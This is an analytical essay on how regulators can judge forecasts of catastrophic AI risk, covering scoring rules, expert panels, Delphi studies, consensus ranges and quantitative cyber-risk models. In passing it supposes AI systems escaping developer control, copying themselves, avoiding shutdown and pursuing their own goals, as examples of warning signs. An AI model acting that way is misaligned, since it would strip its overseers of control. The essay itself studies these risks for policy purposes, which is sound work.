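Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting ordinary events is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Few people, they suggest, would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would still trust superforecasters more than AI experts if they had to choose, but that preference looks weaker now because the experts did better on the tournament's first AI questions.

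The Forecasting Research Institute examined whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers correlated with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With so few questions, the analysis could easily have missed a modest correlation, but nobody can yet use the scores to decide whose extinction estimate to believe. More questions will be settled by 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

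A superforecaster's record also gives little reason to trust a forecast of 0.38%, because the intelligence tournaments deliberately used questions whose writers thought the probability was between 10% and 90%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain this in *False Dichotomy Alert*, and concede that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how fast.

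Still, forecasters seem to have some skill at probabilities below 10%. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who studied geopolitical forecasts with Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using precise numbers instead of words improved accuracy, especially for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But forecasters can study the many mass atrocities that have already happened.

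### Can anyone detect an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that even an enormous record would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that real people tend to make a similar error, overestimating the probability of rare events and avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1.

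The true probabilities in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong on only 1% of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer roughly a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of scoring better.

The calculation compares F's average advantage with the luck in the scores. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. If an event's true probability *p* is below ε, reporting ε instead worsens G's expected Brier score by (ε − *p*)². F's average advantage over all questions, including the 99% that G gets right, is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. For the logarithmic score it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The score on a single question has a variance of around 0.1. The number of questions must be large compared with this variance divided by the square of F's advantage, so it grows in proportion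 to 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score.

However, this assumes that F and G answer different questions, so either may get easier questions or luckier outcomes. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever they agree, and that luck cancels out. The difference between their scores on a question then has a variance of only about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, its average advantage must be about 1.645 times its standard error. The number of questions needed is 1.645² times the variance divided by the square of the advantage, or about 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score.

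| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions with true probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

Only the questions in the last column separate F from G, so a tournament about rare events would need roughly 1,000 questions. If G gives each of 1,000 events a 1% chance, G's forecasts imply that about 10 will happen, but on average only about five will. These numbers are rough because they depend on so few events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that the real sample size is the number of extreme outcomes, however many forecasts there are.

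Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor begin with one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If someone correctly gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that a systematic exaggeration of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has 300 events comparable to extinction from AI, so their argument depends more on the missing reference class than on the scoring rule.

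On many public forecasting sites, people answer different questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that forecasters can improve their average Brier score by choosing what to answer. Someone with an average of 0.16 would expect to worsen it by answering any question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they knew the probability exactly. A regulator comparing two people's public scores could easily be misled, but one running its own tournament can give everyone the same questions.

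Changing the scoring rule would help much less. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) found that giving extra weight to extreme outcomes generally adds little statistical power. It also warns that judging forecasters only on the extreme events that happened can discredit even the best of them. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a separate check of whether forecasts of extremes are reliable, much like counting how many of G's 1% events occur.

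A short record can also make someone who understates a risk look accurate. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving an event a low probability, and infinitely for giving it 0%, but only if the event happens. Over the 24 safe shuttle flights before *Challenger*, NASA's overconfident managers would have scored better than its engineers. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) similarly found, in simulations of financial markets, that standard tests using up to two years of data had little power to detect models that underestimated extreme losses.

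Narayanan and Kapoor think the threat of this punishment encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. They acknowledge in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That is close to the high end, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the right number for calculating expected deaths.

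### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Paying forecasters for accuracy also gives them no incentive to predict extinction, because nobody could collect the payment if it happened. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a company that asks someone how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The forecaster does best by answering zero, because the company won't pay if it goes bankrupt.

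Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score long-range forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about 2100. If forecasters expect the other team to look carefully for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

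But lazy guessing can be a stable outcome, just as careful research can. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy guess is 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say 0, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know someone does, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. Their mathematical model also assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased.

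These assumptions matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. In the model, a forecaster's utility falls with the square of the forecast's distance from the truth and the square of its distance from the other forecasts. A forecaster who cares equally about accuracy and agreement will report 5.5%, and one who cares only about the prize for matching the other team will report 1%. Forecasters who have all learned from the same mistaken source can predict one another perfectly and still be wrong.

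The evidence for the method comes from questions on which forecasters have much better information. In an experiment with 1,284 people, Karger and colleagues asked about topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases less than a month ahead. Participants who tried to match a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate on the main measure as those rewarded for matching reality, and both groups beat people with no reward for accuracy. As Lehmann points out, the panel was a separate group whose members were also rewarded for matching reality. Participants may have reasonably treated its forecasts as a good substitute for the truth. That would be much harder to do with forecasts of extinction.

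In a second study, in August 2020, two teams estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but there were nearly 317,000 by late September. The teams may still have ranked the policies well, but their agreement on the ranking didn't mean their death forecasts were accurate. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

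Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. He found the early results for reciprocal scoring promising, but he thought the evidence for such methods was generally too weak to recommend them for policy yet. One study he cites, however, found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their judgements of low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did.

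Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about extinction. They also worry that forecasters will now converge on the tournament's published medians because they offer an easy answer. If they are right, a later tournament might show much more agreement even if no one had learned more about the risks. The same doubt applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Their skill may reflect a better understanding of the risks, or only of the other participants.

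### How forecasters reply

Forecasters repeat the Bayesian argument that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, dismissed the superforecasting programme as useless for such events and wanted policymakers to focus on avoiding ruin. Tetlock and colleagues replied that governments cannot guard against every imaginable disaster, so they need a way to decide which ones are too improbable to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor make that kind of judgement themselves when they note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions.

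Stating the number also lets other people see what would change it. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. They also forecast whether an AI system will escape its developer's control for a week by 2030. Ana gives this a 60% chance, and says her 10% would rise to 15% if it happened and fall to 2.5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 10%. Ben gives the escape a 5% chance, so his probability of catastrophe after an escape can be at most 0.1%/5%, or 2%. If he says it would be 20%, his forecasts contradict each other and he has to revise at least one of them.

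The forecasts of an escape can be scored in 2030. Ana gave it 12 times the probability that Ben did, so if it happens, that would be good evidence that she understands AI systems better. It would not test her claim that an escape raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%, so the last step of the argument would still depend on judgement.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early-warning questions that are strongly related to the long-run danger but only weakly related to each other. They also suggest asking reciprocal questions alongside questions that can be scored against real outcomes, to learn when the two kinds of score agree, and having forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A simulation could supply 1,000 rare events, which history does not, although skill in a simulation might not carry over to AI.

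Good warning questions are hard to find. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the answers to those questions will do little to settle their dispute. Making a question scorable can also make it less relevant. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the Metaculus forecast was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

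Forecasts about the effects of a policy need especially careful wording. If governments impose strict limits on AI only after a frightening incident, catastrophe could be more likely in futures with strict limits, even if the limits reduce the danger. The same problem arises with masks and Covid-19, because a bad outbreak makes a mask mandate more likely. Karger and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

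The most damaging reply is that if forecasts are unreliable, optimists can't rely on them either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In a footnote, they argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a good principle about what governments owe their citizens, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

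Their argument does succeed against policies that need a precise number. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, in a world of 8 billion people. It would save 24 million lives in expectation at the experts' median of 3%, and about 3 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government might be willing to spend heavily to save either number, and then it would not need to decide which group is right. But if the risk is one in a million, the measure would save only 800 lives in expectation, and no forecaster's record can rule out a risk that low.

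## What is expert agreement worth?

A regulator who cannot check a forecast of catastrophe against events may instead look at how many experts share it. For example, the regulator might have a statement from twelve security experts, ten of whom consider the release of a new AI model acceptable. How much their agreement should reassure the regulator depends on whether they formed their views independently and on what the statement leaves out.

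### When a majority is evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities. If each member of a jury has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members' mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and 98% of the time in a jury of 101. But if each member is right 40% of the time, the majority in the larger jury is right 2% of the time.

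On Condorcet's assumptions, a vote of ten to two for release is strong evidence that the release is acceptable. If each expert is right 60% of the time, each vote for release multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A regulator who started at even odds would end with odds of 1.5⁸, about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%. But if the ten all relied on the same test by the developer, while the two dissenters each ran their own, the ten votes count as only one and the probability falls to 40%.

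Shared mistakes limit the value of averaging forecasts in the same way. Suppose *n* forecasts each have an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives:

Variance of the average = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]

Adding experts shrinks the first term but not the second. With *r* = 0.5 and 1,000 experts, the variance is 0.5005*s*², almost the same as with two independent experts. The table shows how many independent experts a panel is equivalent to.

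| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Correlated errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is, because people who share a mistake give similar answers. Suppose 100 experts' errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.9. Their answers will typically differ from the panel's average by only about 3 points. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would infer from this spread that the average is typically off by about 0.3 points, when it is typically off by about 9.5. The regulator cannot detect the correlation from the answers to a single question, so it has to ask where the experts got their evidence.

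Adding people who rely on different sources helps more than adding people who rely on the same ones. If the errors in a panel of 500 have a correlation of 0.5, another 500 people like them will barely reduce the variance, while 500 people from another field, whose errors are unrelated to the first group's, will halve it. Dempster's and Yager's rules for combining opinions don't solve the problem of correlated errors, since they also assume independent evidence.

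### How to produce agreement, or do without it

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer questions separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the written reasons help people who have misread a question.

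But people may also move towards the middle just because that is where the others are. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 40%, and each then moves halfway to the median of 4%. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates halves, and the average falls from 11.4% to 7.7%, although nobody has offered a new argument. A regulator should therefore want to see the first-round answers, the final answers and the reasons people gave for moving.

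Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that doesn't require experts to agree. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every unknown quantity, and for "seed" questions whose answers only the organiser knows. If an expert's ranges are right, about two of the answers to 20 seed questions should fall outside them. If eight do, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time, the expert is almost certainly overconfident and gets very little weight when the experts' answers are combined. Among experts who are similarly accurate, those with narrower ranges get more weight, so nobody gains by giving uselessly wide ones.

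Researchers have used the method to estimate how much melting ice will raise sea levels. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes a study that asked experts, for example, how many millimetres Greenland's ice would add by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended an earlier study of this kind in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. A 95th percentile does not show how bad the worst 5% of cases could be, and *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that projections of Antarctica's contribution, especially in the tails, depended considerably on how analysts interpreted the experts' answers.

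A regulator could use Cooke's method for near-term questions about AI, with seed questions about recent test scores or security incidents. The method would help much less with estimating extinction risk, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks.

### What 272 experts agreed on

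*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study of AI risks, which ran from September to November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but gave detailed ratings only for those they knew about, so the number rating each risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

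| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, current practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under current practices, and at least 5% for all 24 even with pragmatic efforts. These averages do not show that the experts agreed, because a panel's average is 20% whether everyone says 20% or a quarter say 65% and the rest say 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without precedents, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

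The experts agreed much more about who was exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. Saeri and colleagues asked for ratings on a five-point scale and defined consensus as more than 60% of experts choosing the median and at least 90% choosing a rating within one point of it. For most risks, the experts reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible for addressing them. They also rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

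Agreement was strongest at the extremes. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". This may be partly because the scale stops at 5, so experts who differ over how extreme a vulnerability is all have to choose the same rating. Saeri and colleagues also note that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data cannot settle.

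The experts did not agree on priorities either. When each expert chose three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

"Catastrophic" could also mean very different events, such as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. Counting the first two as equally bad implies that a life is worth at most $100,000, so an expert thinking about money and one thinking about deaths could give the same probability to harms of very different sizes. The probabilities for different risks also can't simply be combined. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for an overall probability.

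### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagree

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study asked experts for ratings and reasons, but a Delphi study does not make two people who disagree work through their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after the XPT had failed to bring its participants' views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" between 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts.

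The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

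Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians who start with the same beliefs cannot disagree about a probability once each knows the other's conclusion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice, and the two groups here clearly started with different beliefs.

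The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly once AI was much more capable than people. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

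The participants looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring the concerned and sceptical groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned participants would learn most from research on making AI do what people intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully sought power.

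Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. These estimates are closer partly because the period is longer and partly because more outcomes count, so the groups disagree about more than dates. The dates still matter a great deal for policy, because a government can wait for evidence if it has until 2450 but may not be able to if it has only until 2045.

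Estimates of risk also depend on how disaster is defined. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general. The lack of movement in their views is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of the scholars it covers reported that beliefs had changed. The AI study's most worrying result may be that each group would learn a lot from hearing that its own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to respond to new evidence. Learning from peers in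 this way is reasonable for each person, but it makes their errors more correlated.

### Disagreement and doubt

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) separates the disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The experts' own uncertainty contributes a variance of 100. Their central estimates are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so disagreement adds another 100, for a total variance of 200.

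LEAP's real experts were close to this even split, with 49% of the variance coming from their own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them, across all the questions that let them express uncertainty. If they all agreed on their central estimates, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. A regulator who wants a realistic range needs to ask each expert for one, because the spread of their best guesses leaves out about half the variance.

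Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average. The disagreement was mainly within these groups, so a panel with one member from each could easily miss most of it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how quickly it would arrive. Better knowledge of AI progress may therefore not resolve the disagreement.

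### What a consensus range can hide

Climate scientists have had to decide what to do when experts can agree on only part of an answer. In its Fourth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range covered six emissions scenarios but, according to a table heading in the summary for policymakers, excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". A month after the summary came out, the climate science blog RealClimate (2007) warned that the rise could exceed 59 cm.

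Scientists had good reason to worry about rapid changes in the ice, because a large part of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf had disintegrated within weeks in 2002 and the glaciers behind it had then sped up. Existing models could not reproduce this. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes and played down extreme ones. According to extracts in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, they pointed out that the IPCC's new upper limit for sea-level rise was lower than the one in its previous report, and that the West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

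The IPCC had disclosed the problem in its full report. It calculated that if ice loss sped up as the world warmed, this would add 10 to 20 cm to the upper limits, and said that nobody could yet judge how likely that was. Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who had worked on the report, replied to the critics in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and called several of their statements misleading. According to Skeptical Science's summary, they argued that the IPCC had openly stated that scientists could not reach a consensus on how much fast melting might add. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2008) answered in their *Response* that qualifications in the text do not make up for numbers in a prominent table.

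The critics have the better argument about how people use such reports. Someone designing a sea wall needs a height, and the figure in the table was 59 cm. The scientists had quantified only what they agreed about and described the rest in words, so the least understood danger was the easiest to leave out of a calculation. Oppenheimer and colleagues compared this with early assessments of ozone loss. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions and left them out of nearly all their models. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 led them to recognise that those reactions were destroying the ozone.

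Consensus reports can give numbers for the disputed part of a question as well as the agreed part. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment did this for sea-level rise. The assessment gave a likely rise of 0.55 to 0.90 metres by 2100 in a high-emissions scenario, counting only processes that scientists could model with medium confidence. For a scenario with even higher emissions, it also gave a projection that included poorly understood ice processes, with an 83rd percentile of 1.61 metres. An engineer can use the higher figure when protecting a nuclear plant and ignore it when building a car park. Readers still have to remember that "low confidence" means the evidence is weak, not that the probability is low.

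The regulator should ask for the same from its panel. Suppose the ten experts who accept the release put the chance of the billion-dollar attack at 1%, and the two dissenters put it at 30%. The average is 5.8%. If the release's benefits are $50 million, it stops being worthwhile at 5%, so a panel can vote ten to two for release even when its average estimate is high enough to justify refusal. The regulator might decide that the dissenters are wrong, but it needs to know their estimates and reasons to do so.

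### Who counts as an expert on AI?

People who train AI models know the most about what the models can do, but a microbiologist may be a better judge of whether a model's instructions would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Neither has special knowledge of how governments would respond. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that experts disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of history and technological change. They want a wider range of people to count as experts. This makes sense for forecasts several decades ahead, but technical knowledge seems to help with nearer ones, since the XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters on the first AI questions.

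Experts' motives are also in dispute. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some of the people warning about AI are chief executives who would profit from regulations that keep out competitors. But Andreessen invests in AI and could lose money if governments restrict it. A company can gain by exaggerating the danger or by playing it down, so a regulator cannot correct for financial interest by adjusting every company's estimate in the same direction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 and began warning about its dangers, attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he was "mildly depressed" himself.

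The selection of experts in a survey can be easier to measure than their motives. LEAP's organisers found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those they had invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results. But LEAP's early questions were mostly about AI's abilities and uses, and selection could matter more for questions about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues, who recruited some of their panel through a public self-nomination form, acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

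Selection is strongest in an open letter, because only people who agree with it sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the uniform view of experts who were deeply divided. The signatures showed that many prominent people were worried, but not how many others had declined to sign.

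The statement gave no probability, date or account of how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it for different reasons. That can make an agreement stronger, just as several independent safety arguments are stronger than one. The statement was a good reason for governments to take the subject seriously and pay for research. But they could not use it to choose between policies, because the right policy depends on the reason for the worry. For example, keeping a powerful model on its developer's own computers makes it harder for terrorists to misuse, but protects people much less if the model itself escapes the developer's control.

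## Can the risk from an AI system be calculated?

A regulator can break a disaster into parts and estimate each separately, as nuclear engineers did with fault trees, instead of asking a panel for one overall probability. Researchers have begun to do this for AI, mostly for cyberattacks. They can calculate the risk of attacks that resemble past ones, but the results vary widely depending on who supplies the estimates, and they leave out attacks that nobody has thought of.

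### Six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method they developed at the research organisation SaferAI. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do without measuring how much harm would follow.

The first step is to choose scenarios. A cyberattack needs an attacker, a target and a method, and standard lists of these give 560 combinations. The modellers keep a few that are plausible, historically common and likely to change with AI. They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

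In the third step, they estimate these factors for a world without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and expert review. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one expert was asked to check, and he objected to all three.

Next they choose indicators of how much an AI model would help attackers. For now these are benchmark scores, because trials that compare people with and without AI are expensive and soon out of date. In the fifth step, experts turn the scores into estimates of uplift. They imagine that a particular benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that model. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, as in a Delphi study.

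The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the damage is to exceed any given amount.

### A small example

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a new model would add to the damage from one kind of ransomware. All the numbers in this table are invented.

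| | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 65 to 260 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 | 38 to 150 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5% to 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 to $500,000 |
| Damage per year | $20 million | $73 million | $18 million to $290 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but together they multiply the damage by 3.7. Each factor's range is from half to double its central value. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $4.6 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $1.2 billion. But if the errors are independent, they will rarely all be large and in the same direction. With log-normal distributions, the 90% range for the total is narrower, from a quarter of the central estimate to four times it. The bottom of that range is still below $20 million, so the regulator could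 not rule out that AI adds nothing.

The errors may not be independent, because an expert who overrates AI's help with one factor may overrate it with all of them. If the errors always moved together, the range would be $4.6 million to $1.2 billion, and the average damage would rise from about $100 million to about $300 million because a few very bad outcomes would pull it up. Murray and colleagues partly allow for linked errors by taking all the estimates in each simulated run from the same expert.

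### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They modeled each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect others. Arrows lead from the AI model's benchmark scores, at the top, to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success at each stage of the attack.

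The attacker must succeed at every stage, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and stealing data. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage given that the previous one succeeded, and multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Small improvements at each stage therefore compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five stages from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 3.1% to 7.8%. Where a stage offers two independent routes with chances *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one works is *p* + *q* − *pq*.

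The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different security experts. The modellers ran a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the AI's estimates, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

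In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Phishing had the largest proportional increase. The modellers also estimated the expected damage with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks they used, and it was again much higher. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a defence that only limits, say, the number of attempts would miss much of the problem.

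The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average regardless of AI's effect. If an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $100 million, its average cost is $10.9 million. An estimator who overlooks the 10% chance will cut that average by about nine-tenths.

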